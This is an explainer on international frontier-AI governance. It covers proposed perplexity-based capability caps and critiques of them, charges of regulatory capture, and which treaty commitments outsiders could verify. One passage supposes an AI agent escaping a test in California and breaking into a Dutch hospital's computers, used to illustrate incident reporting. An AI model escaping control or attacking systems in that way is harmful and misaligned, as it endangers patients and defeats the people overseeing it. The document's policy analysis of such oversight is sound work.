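Suppose a passage has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it had been choosing each time between nearly three equally likely options. A better model that gave them 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would score about 1.6. Companies already calculate the loss when they train a model, so perplexity takes them little extra work to calculate.

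Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on this score and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI went first by publishing its own scores back to GPT-3.5, revealing something about its position to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the measure as a good candidate and quoted a member of METR who preferred it to measuring computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. California's and the EU's thresholds are both based on computation.

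Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he had doubts about loss as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and does not reflect what it learns later through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code. A limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game.

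Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a limit would miss. The study compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines many capability tests. Models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

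Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. It could also overstate how much a cap would slow progress, because companies that could no longer reduce perplexity would put more money into everything else. The cap would still slow progress, but a treaty would also need a limit for reinforcement learning, and there is no agreed measure for that.

### Who gains from rules that companies write

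David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that risk assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a business that adapts many small models cannot.

Lawmakers can address much of this objection by choosing whom the law covers, as California did when it reserved its heaviest duties for the largest developers. Exempting small firms has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

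Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei from the opposite side. Karpf agrees that competition drives companies to take risks and wants regulation to change their incentives. But Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and it was preparing to sell shares. A limit on the pace of development would help whoever was leading. Karpf's complaint is about who should set the pace, and it would also apply to OpenAI's choice of perplexity, a measure for which OpenAI was the first to publish figures.

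The record so far gives some support to both suspicions. The companies have signed voluntary texts in Washington and Paris while Congress has passed nothing, which fits the suspicion that they are trying to forestall a law. They have also asked for legislation that would let the government block their training runs, an odd request from a company that only wants to avoid a law. Anthropic may sincerely want its rivals bound and also benefit from having drafted the terms.

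### Which promises another country could check

A regulator can demand documents from a company based in its own country and question its staff, but a foreign government needs the consent of the company's home state to do either. The proposals differ in how much evidence they would make available to outsiders.

| Proposal | What an outsider could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a model helps to build the next one | Records of how staff used the model | Deciding what counts as helping |
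| Limit on perplexity | The model's score on an agreed text | Access to the model before later training |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company's own staff can see | The company's home state must let them report abroad |
| Shutdown mechanism | A demonstration | It does not prove that anyone would use it |
| Government power to block training | The law itself | The government may never use the power |
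| Reports of serious incidents | Evidence from the victims | Victims may not notice the attack |

The waiting period shows how much work drafters would face. If a treaty required each state to ensure that its developers wait 60 days before using a new model to develop a successor, a company that finished a model on 1 March could not use it for that purpose before 30 April. The drafters would have to decide whether it is a breach if an engineer asks the model on 15 March to find an error in a program that the company later uses to train its next model. An inspector would then need complete records of what staff asked the model to do, and the company keeps those records. Checking them would be more like checking records of seafarers' hours of rest, which many crews falsify, than weighing chemicals in a tank.

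Perplexity looks more exact, but the inspector would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning, and the company could present a weaker model instead. The test text would also have to stay secret, because a company that trained on it could improve the score without improving the model in general. An international institution like the one the Call for Control proposes could hold the text and supervise the test. It would need confidentiality rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, since a model's weights are worth far more to a rival than a chemical reactor's temperature.

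Embedded evaluators could also check whether companies keep their other promises, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any limits on pace. The obstacle for the Paris governments is that most of the companies are American. Anthropic can admit evaluators voluntarily, and it chooses who they are and what they may publish. A treaty could oblige the United States to admit evaluators appointed by an international body, as it admits chemical weapons inspectors. But even for chemical weapons, Congress gave the president the power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and Trump has shown no interest in international rules on AI.

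Promises to report incidents are the easiest of these to check from abroad, because a hack leaves evidence in the victim's country as well as in the company's. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the computers of a Dutch hospital. California's law may require the company to tell the state, but it does not require anyone to tell the Netherlands. If the company signed the Paris AI Call, it has recognised the value of sharing such information. Under Wong's pilot, the Dutch authorities would record the incident in agreed categories and could ask why the company's side had not reported it. Governments could later build a binding duty on the categories they had tested.

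The same reasoning favours the channel between Washington and Beijing. Each government can compare what the other tells it with what its own companies and agencies have seen. Neither has published rules on which incidents the other must report. Trump was playing down the agreements from Xi's visit to Washington five days after they began to emerge. He said the United States was leading, so "Why would I want to do anything?"
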